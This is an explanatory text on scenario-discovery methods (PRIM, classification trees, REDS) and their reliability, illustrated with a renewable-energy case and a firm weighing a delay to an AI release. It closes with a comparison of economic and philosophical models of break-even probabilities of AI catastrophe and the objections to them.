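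The result is only a "quasi" p-value because PRIM's choices break the assumptions of an ordinary significance test, and the resulting errors can understate or overstate the evidence. The calculation treats the 50 futures as a fresh sample, although all of them belong to the 60 that supplied the 60% rate, and this makes the restriction look weaker than it is. The limit on C excluded ten futures, of which only one was a case, compared with the six expected at a 60% rate. Ten futures drawn at random from the 60 would include one case or none less than one time in a thousand. But that figure exaggerates the evidence, because PRIM searched for slices with few cases.

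The analyst should therefore also consider what is known about the input. The company's forecast of C is accurate to within $0.03bn, so C can change the regret of delay by at most that amount, which is small compared with the $0.1bn that defines a failure. Dropping the restriction on C leaves a box defined only by p and ℓ, with slightly higher coverage (90%) and a density of 60%. The simpler box is probably better for a discussion among executives.

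The resampling test checks whether the whole box is reproducible, according to Uncertain Futures, a website on planning methods. The software draws a random half of the ensemble, runs PRIM on it, finds the box whose coverage is closest to the original's, and records which inputs that box restricts. It does this ten times by default, then repeats the comparison using density instead of coverage. If p and ℓ appear in all ten boxes but C appears in only three, the analyst has another reason to drop C.

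A high score is weaker evidence than it seems because the ten samples are not independent. Any two random halves of the same ensemble share, on average, half their futures, so an accidental pattern in the full set will often appear in most of the samples. A stricter test is to run the model on new futures and check the density of the old box there, if the company can do the extra runs.

### Software

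Two free packages made PRIM widely available for scenario discovery. RAND's *sdtoolkit-package* (2011) documents the older one, sdtoolkit, which Bryant wrote for the statistics language R. The package guides the user through each choice and automatically runs the quasi-p-value and resampling tests. It also drops the least important restrictions from boxes on the trajectory and shows the resulting boxes. Some of these have better coverage and density than their neighbours while restricting fewer inputs. The last release was in February 2014, according to RDocumentation's *sdtoolkit* (2014). The newer package, the EMA Workbench, which Jan Kwakkel developed in Python, can also handle categorical inputs. Hadka's *PRIM* offers the Workbench's PRIM code as a separate package for people who do not need the rest.

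The packages have different default settings:

| Setting | sdtoolkit | EMA Workbench |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the box's futures removed in each peel | 10% | 5% |
| Share added in each paste | 5% | 5% |
| Smallest box allowed, as a share of the ensemble | 0.1% | 5% |
| Criterion for choosing a slice | Density afterwards | Gain in density per unit of data removed |

With an ensemble of 200 futures, the EMA Workbench stops peeling when about 10 futures remain in the box, while sdtoolkit's minimum is less than one future and so has no effect. The last boxes from sdtoolkit could have a density of 100% but contain only a few futures, which would make them worthless as evidence. Anyone publishing a box should report these settings so that others can reproduce the search.

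### Bryant and Lempert's renewable-energy case

Bryant and Lempert's own example was a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know when this would be unacceptably expensive. They varied nine inputs to an existing simulation model, including the supply of cheap biomass and the response of transport demand to prices, and drew 882 futures by Latin hypercube sampling. The policy was too expensive in 89 of them, about 10%.

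Bryant later shared the data, and EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis with a 10% peel. The tutorial's figures differ slightly from those in the 2010 article because the two programs choose slices and handle ties differently, but it reports that the overall conclusions are the same. The last box on the trajectory had a density of 100%, but it restricted six inputs and covered only 51% of the expensive futures. Following Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial chose an earlier box that restricted four inputs and contained 87 futures, 67 of them expensive, which gave it a coverage of 75.3% and a density of 77.0%.

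| Input | Range tested | Limit in the box | Quasi-p-value | Share of resamples that restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass (million tons) | 450 to 1,000 | Below 756 | Under 0.00001 | 100% |
| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | Between −0.42 and −0.2 | Under 0.00001 | 100% |
| Backstop price of biomass ($ per ton) | 90 to 200 | Above 150 | Under 0.00001 | 100% |
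| Biofuel production cost ($ per unit) | 67 to 134 | Above 73 | 0.16 | 90% |

The backstop price is what extra biomass costs once the cheap supply runs out. An elasticity of −0.42 means that demand falls by 0.42% when the price rises by 1%. The box therefore contains futures in which cheap biomass is scarce, extra biomass is costly, and drivers hardly cut back when prices rise. In those futures, the policy was likely to be too expensive.

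The two tests gave conflicting results for the restriction on production cost. The tutorial dropped it as insignificant, although it reappeared in nine of ten resamples. The restriction excludes only the lowest 8% of the cost range. It removed eight futures from the box, of which only one was expensive, while about six would be expected at the box's usual rate. Cheap biofuel production therefore probably does help keep the policy affordable. A better reason for dropping the restriction is that it adds a fourth condition to the description for very little benefit. Without it, the box has 95 futures, of which 68 are expensive, so coverage rises to 76.4% and density falls to 71.6%.

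The simpler box uses three of the nine inputs and contains roughly three-quarters of the expensive futures. Outside it, the policy was too expensive in 21 of 787 futures, or 2.7%. A legislator worried about cost could therefore concentrate on biomass supplies and fuel demand and spend less time on the other six inputs, including the behaviour of the oil market.

The tutorial then searched those 787 futures for a second box. It set a minimum density of 80%, but the best box reached only 35%. (The tutorial calls this figure coverage, but no whole number of the 21 remaining cases gives 35.4%.) The other expensive futures had no single cause that a box could describe, so Bryant and Lempert's three conditions explain most of the policy's failures but are not a complete list of its risks.

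## How reliable the discovered scenarios are

PRIM returns a box whatever the shape of the region where a plan fails. In the two-input delay example, where the cases of interest lie below the curve p × (1 − ℓ) = 1%, the best single box that contains only those cases covers 56% of them. Adding a second box, with p below 1.41% and ℓ above 0.29, raises coverage to 76%, and the best set of three boxes reaches 83%. Each extra box fits the curve more closely but gives the reader another rule to remember.

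### Rotating the inputs

Taking logarithms straightens the decision boundary. With all five inputs, p · r · (1 − ℓ) · H = C becomes

ln p + ln r + ln(1 − ℓ) + ln H − ln C = 0

On logarithmic axes, this is a flat plane. Taking logarithms alone does not help PRIM, because a limit on ln p is also a limit on p, so the algorithm peels away the same futures in the same order. The plane slopes across the axes while the sides of a box run parallel to them, so boxes still approximate the plane in steps.

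Dalal, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations*, therefore rotated the axes before running PRIM. Their method, PCA-PRIM, chooses the new axes using principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main directions in which data vary. Each new axis is a weighted sum of the original inputs. If one of these axes were ln p + ln(1 − ℓ), a single limit on it would capture every failure in the two-input example and no other cases.

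That rule is easy to translate back into "p × (1 − ℓ) is below 1%", but most weighted sums are harder to read. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) gives the example of a rule that adds 0.6 times GDP growth to 1.2 times investment risk, subtracts 0.4 times the fuel price, and requires the total to be at most 2.5. A policymaker would struggle to check or explain this rule. The method also handles categories poorly, such as which law is in force, and it rotates the whole input space only once, so it cannot follow a boundary whose slope changes direction from place to place. Dalal and colleagues tested it on ten artificial data sets, eight with five inputs and two with 15, all built to have sloping boundaries. This is a fair test of whether rotation can handle such boundaries, but it does not show how often they occur in real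 models.

### Classification trees

The main alternative to PRIM is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). It splits the ensemble in two at the input and value that best separate failures from other futures, then splits each part the same way until the groups are small or nearly pure. The final groups that are mostly failures become the scenarios.

In 2008, Lempert, Bryant and Bankes compared CART and PRIM on simple shapes made from tapered and intersecting barrels, in three and ten dimensions. According to ter Horst and colleagues, the comparison found that CART runs without any choices by the analyst but tends to produce many boxes. In an earlier paper, Arzamasov writes that the comparison found PRIM more interactive and less work afterwards. He adds that CART's boxes vary a lot from one sample to another, and that PRIM has the same weakness to some extent.

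Researchers at Delft University of Technology ran the 2026 comparison. They drew 10,000 points in two dimensions and marked those inside a known shape as cases of interest. They also marked some points just outside it, to imitate the blurred boundaries of real models. Besides PRIM and CART, they tested HHCART(D), a tree whose splits can slope, which they had picked from six such candidates.

| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
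|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle turned by 45° | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| | HHCART(D), four levels of splits | 1 | 88% | 79% |
| | HHCART(D), six levels of splits | 3 | 83% | 83% |

HHCART(D) did not find the four sloping lines that would have described the rectangle exactly. It tries only a limited set of directions and chooses the split that is best at each step. On the barbell, its single region had four sloping sides, each defined by a weighted sum, and the six-level version needed seven such conditions. Ter Horst and colleagues judged the small gains in coverage and density not worth the added complexity, and concluded that PRIM still appears to be the algorithm of choice.

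The results support that conclusion only in comparison with trees, because the study did not test PCA-PRIM or any of the methods in the next part of this section. It also used 10,000 points and only two inputs, both relevant, whereas PRIM does worst with small samples and many inputs. The researchers chose the PRIM boxes by hand from the peeling trajectory, as an analyst would, but they knew the true shape, which an analyst would not. One of them, Kwakkel, also developed the most widely used PRIM software.

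### Boxes that change with the sample

With 200 futures and a 5% peel, PRIM chooses its first cut by comparing slices of 10 futures. If the plan truly fails in a fraction μ of the futures in a slice, the observed fraction in a random sample of n has a variance of

μ(1 − μ) / n

For μ = 20% and n = 10, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so PRIM can easily remove the wrong slice. Later slices contain even fewer futures. Latin hypercube sampling reduces the error somewhat, but not enough to make the choice of slice reliable.

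Kwakkel shows the effect with Bryant and Lempert's renewable-energy data. In the density version of the resampling test, each of the nine inputs was restricted in at least 80% of the boxes, including the shift in oil supply, which is not one of the three conditions that explain most of the failures.

PRIM can also settle on a poor box because it always takes the best single step. Suppose a plan fails when two inputs are both high or both low. Removing a slice from either end of either input leaves the density almost unchanged, so chance decides the first cuts. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, proposed running PRIM many times, each time on a random resample of the futures and a random subset of the inputs. The analyst then keeps every box that no other box beats on both coverage and density. (Bagging normally means averaging many models.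 This method averages nothing, so Arzamasov prefers the older term "bumping".)

Kwakkel replaced peeling with a many-objective evolutionary algorithm. It starts with a population of boxes, repeatedly alters and combines their limits, and keeps those that do well on coverage, density and the number of restricted inputs together. It rejects any box with a restriction that fails the quasi-p-value test. He compared it on two published data sets with a more careful use of PRIM. For this, he ran PRIM separately on different combinations of the significant inputs and pooled the results. The evolutionary search was slightly better but took a lot of computing. An analyst can probably get most of the benefit from the pooled PRIM runs.

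Arzamasov and Böhm (2021) ran the largest head-to-head test in *REDS*, and the method they proposed performed best. That method, also called REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios), trains a predictive model on the simulated futures, generates a much larger set of new input combinations, uses the model to label each one as a failure or not, and runs PRIM on the result. With 100,000 new points, the first slices contain 5,000 points each, and the sampling error above falls from 13 percentage points to about 0.6. The predictive model introduces its own errors, however, so REDS does better when the model's typical error in a slice is smaller than the sampling error REDS removes.

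The test used 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electricity grid, with between three and 30 inputs. For each of them, Arzamasov and Böhm drew 50 samples, searched every sample with each method, and scored the boxes on 20,000 new points. These are the averages for samples of 400:

| Measure | PRIM, 5% peel | PRIM, tuned peel | Bagged boxes, tuned | REDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the last box on new points | 81.1% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 92.6% |
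| Area under the coverage–density curve (higher is better) | 41.3 | 45.9 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| Overlap between boxes from different samples | 42.7% | 47.3% | 44.9% | 53.6% |
| Inputs restricted | 7.75 | 4.32 | 3.54 | 3.57 |
| Irrelevant inputs restricted | 2.77 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

"Tuned" means the settings were chosen by cross-validation, which fits a method to part of the data and scores it on the rest. The overlap between two boxes is their shared volume divided by the total volume they cover together. REDS here uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction.

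Tuning the peel is the easiest improvement in the table to make, because it needs no new runs and no change to the algorithm. Ordinary PRIM restricted nearly three inputs that had no effect on the outcome, and tuning removed almost all of these restrictions. Bagged boxes were slightly denser than those from tuned PRIM but agreed less across samples. With 400 runs, REDS produced denser boxes than tuned PRIM did with 800 (92.6% against 90.5%). With 200 runs, its boxes overlapped more across samples than those of any PRIM version did with 800 (51.3% against 49.0%). Arzamasov and Böhm therefore estimate that REDS needs 50% to 75% fewer simulation runs, depending on the measure.

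On a test function with 20 inputs and 800 runs, boxes from different samples overlapped by only 15% for ordinary PRIM, 17% for tuned PRIM and 28% for REDS, the best of the three. These are the last and smallest boxes on each trajectory, so an analyst who stopped earlier would probably see more overlap. Still, the exact limits of a box found among many inputs deserve little trust, even when its density is high.

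REDS may also do less well when failures are rare. In the test functions, 8% to 67% of points were cases of interest, so a sample of 400 contained at least about 30. With only a handful of failures, a predictive model may smooth over a small region that the simulation would have revealed.

Arzamasov and Böhm also criticize earlier comparisons. Those by Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen and by Dalal and colleagues scored methods on the same data the methods had searched, and several studies, including the one that introduced bagged boxes, used fewer than four data sets. In a demonstration with a different box-finding algorithm, the untuned version scored better than the tuned one on the searched data but worse on new data. The advantage that Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found for their alternative peeling criteria is therefore less certain than it appears from their figures.

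### Input ranges

A box depends on the ranges the analyst chose to sample, and better algorithms cannot remove that dependence. The table shows how the simple box "p below 1.5%" from the two-input delay example performs in large uniform samples drawn from different ranges. Cases of interest are still those with regret above $0.1bn.

| Range of p | Range of ℓ | Share of all futures that are cases | Coverage of the box | Density of the box |
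|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 5% | 0 to 0.5 | 20% | 92% | 81% |
| 0.5% to 10% | 0 to 0.5 | 9% | 92% | 81% |
| 0.5% to 5% | 0 to 0.25 | 14% | 100% | 65% |
| 1% to 5% | 0 to 0.5 | 10% | 80% | 62% |
| 0.1% to 5% | 0 to 0.5 | 26% | 94% | 87% |

The box and the formula are the same in every row. Raising the upper limit on p adds futures only outside the box, so the density does not change. Narrowing the range of ℓ lowers the density by 16 percentage points, even though the box does not limit ℓ. Anyone who publishes a box should therefore report the ranges of all inputs, including those the box does not limit.

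None of these densities is the probability that delay fails when p is below 1.5%. Suppose the company believes that, if p is below 1.5%, all values of p from 1% to 1.5% are equally likely, as are all values of ℓ from 0 to 0.2. The probability of regret above $0.1bn is then 23%, compared with the box's density of 81% in the original sample. Someone with different beliefs can get their own figure by weighting the futures inside the box by those beliefs, without running the model again.

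The range sampled for an input can also determine which box an algorithm returns. Arzamasov and Böhm describe a model with one input. The model always produces a case of interest when the input is below 1, does so half the time on average between 1 and 2, and never does above 2. A common formula for balancing a box's size against its purity selects the box from 0 to 1 if the sampled range ends below 3, and the box from 0 to 2 if it ends above 3. PRIM is less vulnerable to this because its trajectory contains both boxes and its slope changes suddenly at each.

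Reliability also depends on how finely the analyst samples each range. Steinmann (2018), in *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, quotes advice from 2007 that sampling the two ends of a range, and perhaps a few values in between, is ordinarily enough. That is reasonable when results change smoothly, but models with feedback loops can behave very differently after a small change in an input, and a few widely spaced values can miss that difference.

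### The failure limit

Changing the definition of failure can alter a box's scores even more. These are the results for "p below 1.5%" with the original ranges and three different limits on regret:

| Delay fails if its regret is above | Share of all futures that are cases | Coverage of the box | Density of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 35% | 63% | 100% |
| $0.1bn | 20% | 92% | 81% |
| $0.2bn | 4% | 100% | 19% |

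An advocate of immediate release could use the first row to claim that delay always fails when p is below 1.5%, while an advocate of delay could use the third to claim that it rarely does, even though both rows describe the same box and the same futures. This matters little if a regulator or a budget sets the limit, but an analyst who has picked a round number should repeat the search with several other limits.

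A single limit can also hide differences between failures. Steinmann gives the example of two model results over time, one constant and the other swinging above and below the same value. Comparing their averages would show no difference, comparing their highest values would show one, and comparing their values on a particular date could do either. A water plan might fail in one future because supply is always slightly short and in another because of a severe drought every ten years. These failures need different remedies, but a limit on total cost might put both in the same box.

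Steinmann's remedy is to group the simulated histories by shape, using clustering algorithms, and then run PRIM on each group to find boxes. In two simple models, of an insect population and an oscillating chemical reaction, the boxes roughly matched the boundaries between types of behaviour, which mathematicians can derive directly. The third model, of shale gas, was too complex for that check, though the groups still led to usable boxes. The analyst still has to choose the clustering algorithm and the number of groups, and someone has to decide which kinds of behaviour count as failure, so Steinmann goes too far in claiming that the method removes subjective judgement.

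### Assumptions that never varied

The model's equations can be wrong as well as its inputs, and the company cannot detect this from a box. Suppose the six months of safety work also produce fixes that the company can apply to its older models, saving $0.1bn that the formula for D leaves out. The regret of delay then exceeds $0.1bn only when p × (1 − ℓ) is below 0.5%, and the density of "p below 1.5%" falls from 81% to 19%. The company would still get 81% if it ran the original formula a million times, tuned the peel and tested the box on new futures.

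Analysts usually deal with this by turning a doubt about structure into another input. The company could add the saving on older models as a number between $0 and $0.2bn, or add a switch that selects one of several formulas. It can then use PRIM to find out whether delay fails under one formula but not another, and so at least learn which disagreement to resolve. However, the switch can include only formulas that somebody has thought of.

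Steinmann objects that this practice blurs a useful distinction between uncertainties that research could reduce, which are often about numbers, and those it could not, which are often about structure. A planner can monitor the price of fuel if a box restricts it, but if the box restricts a switch between two theories of how rivals behave, there may be nothing to monitor until after the decision. Analysts could mark which restrictions in a box represent doubts about structure.

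### Whether people decide better with discovered scenarios

Researchers chose coverage, density and the number of restrictions as measures because they expected them to matter to users. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) tested part of that expectation in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, using two behavioural experiments and structured interviews with experts.

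Scenarios from rotated inputs can be more accurate and need fewer conditions, but people in the experiments preferred them mainly when the rotation combined conceptually similar inputs. People might therefore accept a rule about p × (1 − ℓ), because both inputs concern how much risk the delay can remove. They would probably not accept a rule that added the effectiveness of safety work to the benefits forgone, even if it had perfect coverage and density.

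In the interviews, the experts found traditional scenarios, which people write without a simulation, easier to understand and most useful for deciding what an analysis should cover. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for seeing trade-offs and choosing between options. A planning group could reasonably use traditional scenarios at the start of a study and computer-derived ones near the end.

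These findings concern what people liked and considered useful, but people can prefer a clear scenario and still choose badly with it. One of the researchers, Lempert, also helped to develop scenario discovery. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring decisions in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, which reports an experiment with a simulated fishery. They noted that there had been little experimental research on the effects of scenarios or forecasts. Their experiment compared scenarios with forecasts, so it cannot show whether people choose better with boxes found by an algorithm than with scenarios written by hand.

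## Break-even probabilities of catastrophe for building or forgoing advanced AI

The delay example is about waiting six months, but economists and philosophers have also asked how likely advanced AI would have to be to kill everyone before people would do better never to build it. Three models give break-even probabilities between 0.28% and 97%.

The models share one structure. Let V₀ be the value of the future without the AI, V₁ its value if people build the AI and all goes well, and x the probability that the AI kills everyone instead, an outcome worth zero. Building is better if (1 − x) · V₁ is greater than V₀, so the break-even probability is

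x* = 1 − V₀ / V₁

The break-even probability of catastrophe, x*, is 50% if success would double the value of the future, but about 1% if success would add only 1%. The models give different results because they use different values for the futures with and without advanced AI.

### Jones: wealth against survival

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from what Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death. This puts a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. He then converts consumption into wellbeing with the function

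u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū makes a year of life today worth six years' consumption. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), wellbeing has no upper limit, and each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 to today's level of 6. When γ is 2, the function becomes 7 − 1/c, so wellbeing stays below 7 however much consumption grows.

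In his simpler model, people can run the AI for as long as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, people reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have accepted a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ at 2, they stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, the total risk is 2%.

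The 33% is the total risk at the best stopping point, not strictly a break-even value. If the same 55-fold gain came as a single gamble, wellbeing would rise from 6 to 10 and x* would be 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The model's break-even yearly risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%. Above that, the AI is not worth switching on, whatever the value of γ. This is why Jones finds that doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal period of use from 40 years to zero.

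His fuller model is a single choice between building and never building. The value of each future is

V = ∫ e^(−(ρ − b + m)t) · u(c) dt

where ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. He sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so each later year counts for about 2% less than the one before. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. For γ = 2, this gives

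V₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

V₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

and x* is 4.9%. He repeats the calculation for an AI that brings infinite consumption at once, and for one that raises growth to 10% and also halves the death rate.

| γ | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
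| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower two rows because wellbeing is already close to its ceiling, but longer life adds a lot because its value has no ceiling in this model. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which alone gives a break-even probability of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%.

The results also depend on how well people would do without AI. If consumption did not grow at all in that case, x* for γ = 2 would be 12% instead of 4.9%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reports that Houlden extended Jones's work in 2024 to include growth without AI and safety progress from pausing. The simpler model leaves out ordinary growth. If consumption also rises by 2% a year without further use of the AI, and the planner discounts the future at 2%, the planner with logarithmic utility stops after 30 years instead of 40 and accepts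 a 26% risk instead of 33%, because extinction would now destroy a future that was going to improve anyway.

### Bostrom: years of life

In his basic comparison, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only how long people now alive can expect to live, and leaves out wealth. He likens building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine.

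If the yearly chance of death is constant at m, remaining life expectancy is 1/m. Let m₀ and q₀ be the death rate and the quality of life without superintelligence, and m₁ and q₁ the same quantities after a successful launch. Building raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

(1 − x) · q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

Bostrom takes 40 years as the average remaining life expectancy today. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, the break-even probability x* is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, people would have an average of 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years left, two more than they have now.

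The break-even probability x* depends heavily on the assumed remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years if AI succeeds. If success raised it only to 60 years, x* would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The calculation also assumes that a year of life is worth the same whenever it comes. His appendix adds a discount rate ρ, which gives x* = 1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ) when quality of life is unchanged.

| Remaining life after success | Quality of life | Discount rate | Break-even probability |
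|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Same | 0 | 97% |
| 1,400 years | Same | 1.5% | 61% |
| 1,400 years | Same | 3% | 44% |
| 1,400 years | Same | 5% | 32% |
| 60 years | Same | 0 | 33% |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 0 | 67% |
| 60 years | Same | 3% | 15% |

Bostrom's basic formula values a coin toss between doubling one's remaining life and dying at once the same as declining it, but he acknowledges that few people would take that bet. He therefore also tries a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. He uses a mild curvature from health economics, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This lowers x*, the break-even probability of catastrophe, only from 97% to 93% in the undiscounted choice between building advanced AI now and never building it.

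A ceiling on the value of a long life would matter far more. If 1,400 years were worth no more to a person than 60, x* would be 33% again. He considers one such view, that a life is full at about 70, and rejects it. He argues that people may see little value in extra years today because old age brings illness and loss, which he assumes superintelligence would cure. That is a reasonable answer for the years just after 70, but there is no evidence about how people would value the years after 800.

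### Growiec and Prettner: a future already close to its ceiling

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, return to consumption and consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They argue that this AI would bring explosive growth only if people also handed over the important decisions, since human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. In their model, consumption grows by 30% a year after a handover if the AI's goals are compatible with human flourishing, and everyone dies immediately if they are not. Without a handover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction.

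Their planner's utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. (They write θ for γ.) When γ is above 1, wellbeing cannot exceed 1/(γ − 1). The value of a future in which consumption starts at C₀ and grows at rate g is then

V = [1/ρ − C₀^(1−γ) / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)] / (γ − 1)

In their baseline, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate ρ is 3%, which gives an x* of 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper has 0.0028%, but the table above it and the later discussion give 0.28%.) Their published results imply that C₀ is about 47,000. At that level, V₀ is 66.43 and V₁ is 66.62, while infinite consumption forever would be worth 66.67. People without the AI already have 99.6% of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could bring, so they have almost nothing to gain from building it.

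Growiec and Prettner also report that if extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would build the AI only if the delay were at least 196 years. This reflects the same tolerance for risk, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after 196 years is worth about 0.28% of the whole future.

### What separates 0.28% from 97%

| | Jones | Bostrom, basic formula | Growiec and Prettner, baseline |
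|---|---|---|---|
| What success brings | Wealth, and longer life in some versions | Longer life, and better life in some versions | Wealth |
| Upper limit on wellbeing | Only if γ is above 1 | None | Yes |
| Yearly discount, including deaths | 2% | Deaths only | 3% |
| Whose lives count | Present and future people | People now alive | Present and future people |
| Alternative to building | Never | Never | Never |

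When Growiec and Prettner switch to logarithmic utility, which puts no upper limit on wellbeing, x* rises from 0.28% to 45%. Removing the limit could explain the rise, but the switch also changes the value of a year of life. Jones adjusts his utility function for each γ so that a year of life is always worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner do not, so in their model the value of a year of life rises steeply with γ. The last column below shows what their x* would be with Jones's figure of six.

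| γ | Worth of a year of life, in years' consumption | Published x* | x* if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

A ceiling on wellbeing still greatly lowers the break-even probability, but it does not by itself produce figures below 1%. For an American consuming $40,000 a year, the baseline implies that one year of life is worth about $17m, or 430 times annual consumption, against the $250,000 that Jones derives from estimates of the value of a life. The factor of 430 comes from measuring consumption against a very low minimum, not from a judgement that humanity's survival is worth more than the sum of individual lives, though people might reasonably hold that view. Growiec and Prettner themselves call using this kind of function for existential risk "uncharted territory". Given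 their other assumptions, 16% is easier to defend than 0.28%.

Longer life makes an even larger difference, especially when combined with discounting. The next table adds the death rates from Bostrom's formula to the Growiec and Prettner baseline, which is otherwise unchanged, including its ceiling and very high value of life.

| Remaining life expectancy after success | Discount rate | Break-even probability |
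|---|---|---|
| 40 years, unchanged | 3% | 0.27% |
| 40 years, unchanged | 0 | 0.28% |
| 1,400 years | 3% | 44% |
| 1,400 years | 0 | 97% |

Two changes are therefore enough to turn the lowest of the three published figures into the highest. Removing the discount rate has no effect on x* if lifespans don't increase, but more than doubles it if people live for 1,400 years. The economic growth rate hardly matters in the last two rows, because nearly all the gain comes from extra years of life.

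Greater patience can raise or lower the break-even probability x*, in both cases because it gives more weight to the distant future. Jones lowers the discount rate so far that future generations count almost as much as the present one. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, x* then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their table supports this for logarithmic utility, but at γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, x* falls from 0.28% to 0.08% as the discount rate drops from 3% to 0.2%. Patience can lower x* because ordinary growth would have made people in distant centuries rich anyway.

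Counting future people can also undo the 97%. Suppose that for every person now alive, people not yet born will live a total of F years if humanity survives, and that F is the same with or without superintelligence. The break-even probability is then

x* = 1 − (40 + F) / (1,400 + F)

x* is 57% if F is 1,000 and 12% if F is 10,000. Growiec and Prettner note that natural risks alone would probably leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years. With a constant population for 300,000 years, x* is about 0.45%, even though everyone now alive still stands to gain 1,360 years. These figures assume that F stays the same. In Jones's model the birth rate is fixed, so when people live longer, more of them are alive in every later generation and success is worth more. If a crowded world had fewer births, that extra gain would shrink or disappear. AI might also raise F by preventing pandemics or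 nuclear war, or lower it by making them more likely.

All three calculations compare building AI with never building it. Suppose instead that people could wait a year, and that safety work in that year would cut the risk by a tenth. On Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, with no discounting, building now beats waiting only if the risk is below about 20%. A 50% risk would be acceptable if the only alternative were never building, but too high if people could wait. Jones similarly says that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer reduce the risk, and that calculations like his would apply only then. Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait, and for many of his parameter settings he recommends only a short pause.

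The three papers also define catastrophe somewhat differently. Bostrom's x is the probability that AI kills everyone. He points out that the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher, since it might leave some people alive. Growiec and Prettner count humanity's permanent disempowerment as doom, although their calculation gives it the same value as extinction. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of losing control of AI and a 10% chance of extinction has to know which number to compare with x*. A break-even probability of 0.28% or 97% is usable as evidence for or against building advanced AI only if its assumptions are stated.

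### Objections to the life-expectancy comparison

Bostrom's formula uses only average remaining life, so it gives the same answer for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that x can be read either way. Critics object that almost everyone would refuse to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Yet the gamble looks worse than the killing to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the killing would leave some 240 million people to have descendants and the gamble would probably leave nobody. The critics conclude that anyone who rejects the killing should also reject the gamble.

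He replies that the formula shows when superintelligence would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. The paper then adds discounting, diminishing returns and priority for the worse off, and states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also argues that a lottery to decide whom to kill may be wrong for reasons that do not apply to letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Such a lottery would also leave its victims and survivors with vastly unequal lives, which some people would object to even if everyone had faced the same odds.

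The reply about the formula's purpose is fair, but it does not answer the objection. His later calculations change the level of risk at which people should launch, but they still treat a given chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of that share of people. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is also hard to maintain if a company launches a system it believes will probably kill everyone. The point about inequality does distinguish the two cases, but it favours the one in which everyone might die.

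The other two models make the same assumption. Jones says that his planner treats the death of 10% of people like a 10% chance of extinction. He adds that many people feel the two are different, which could justify a lower break-even probability. Growiec and Prettner give a possible reason: a population can make up for individual deaths by having children, but cannot recover from the death of everyone at once. They argue that this might make humanity less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths.

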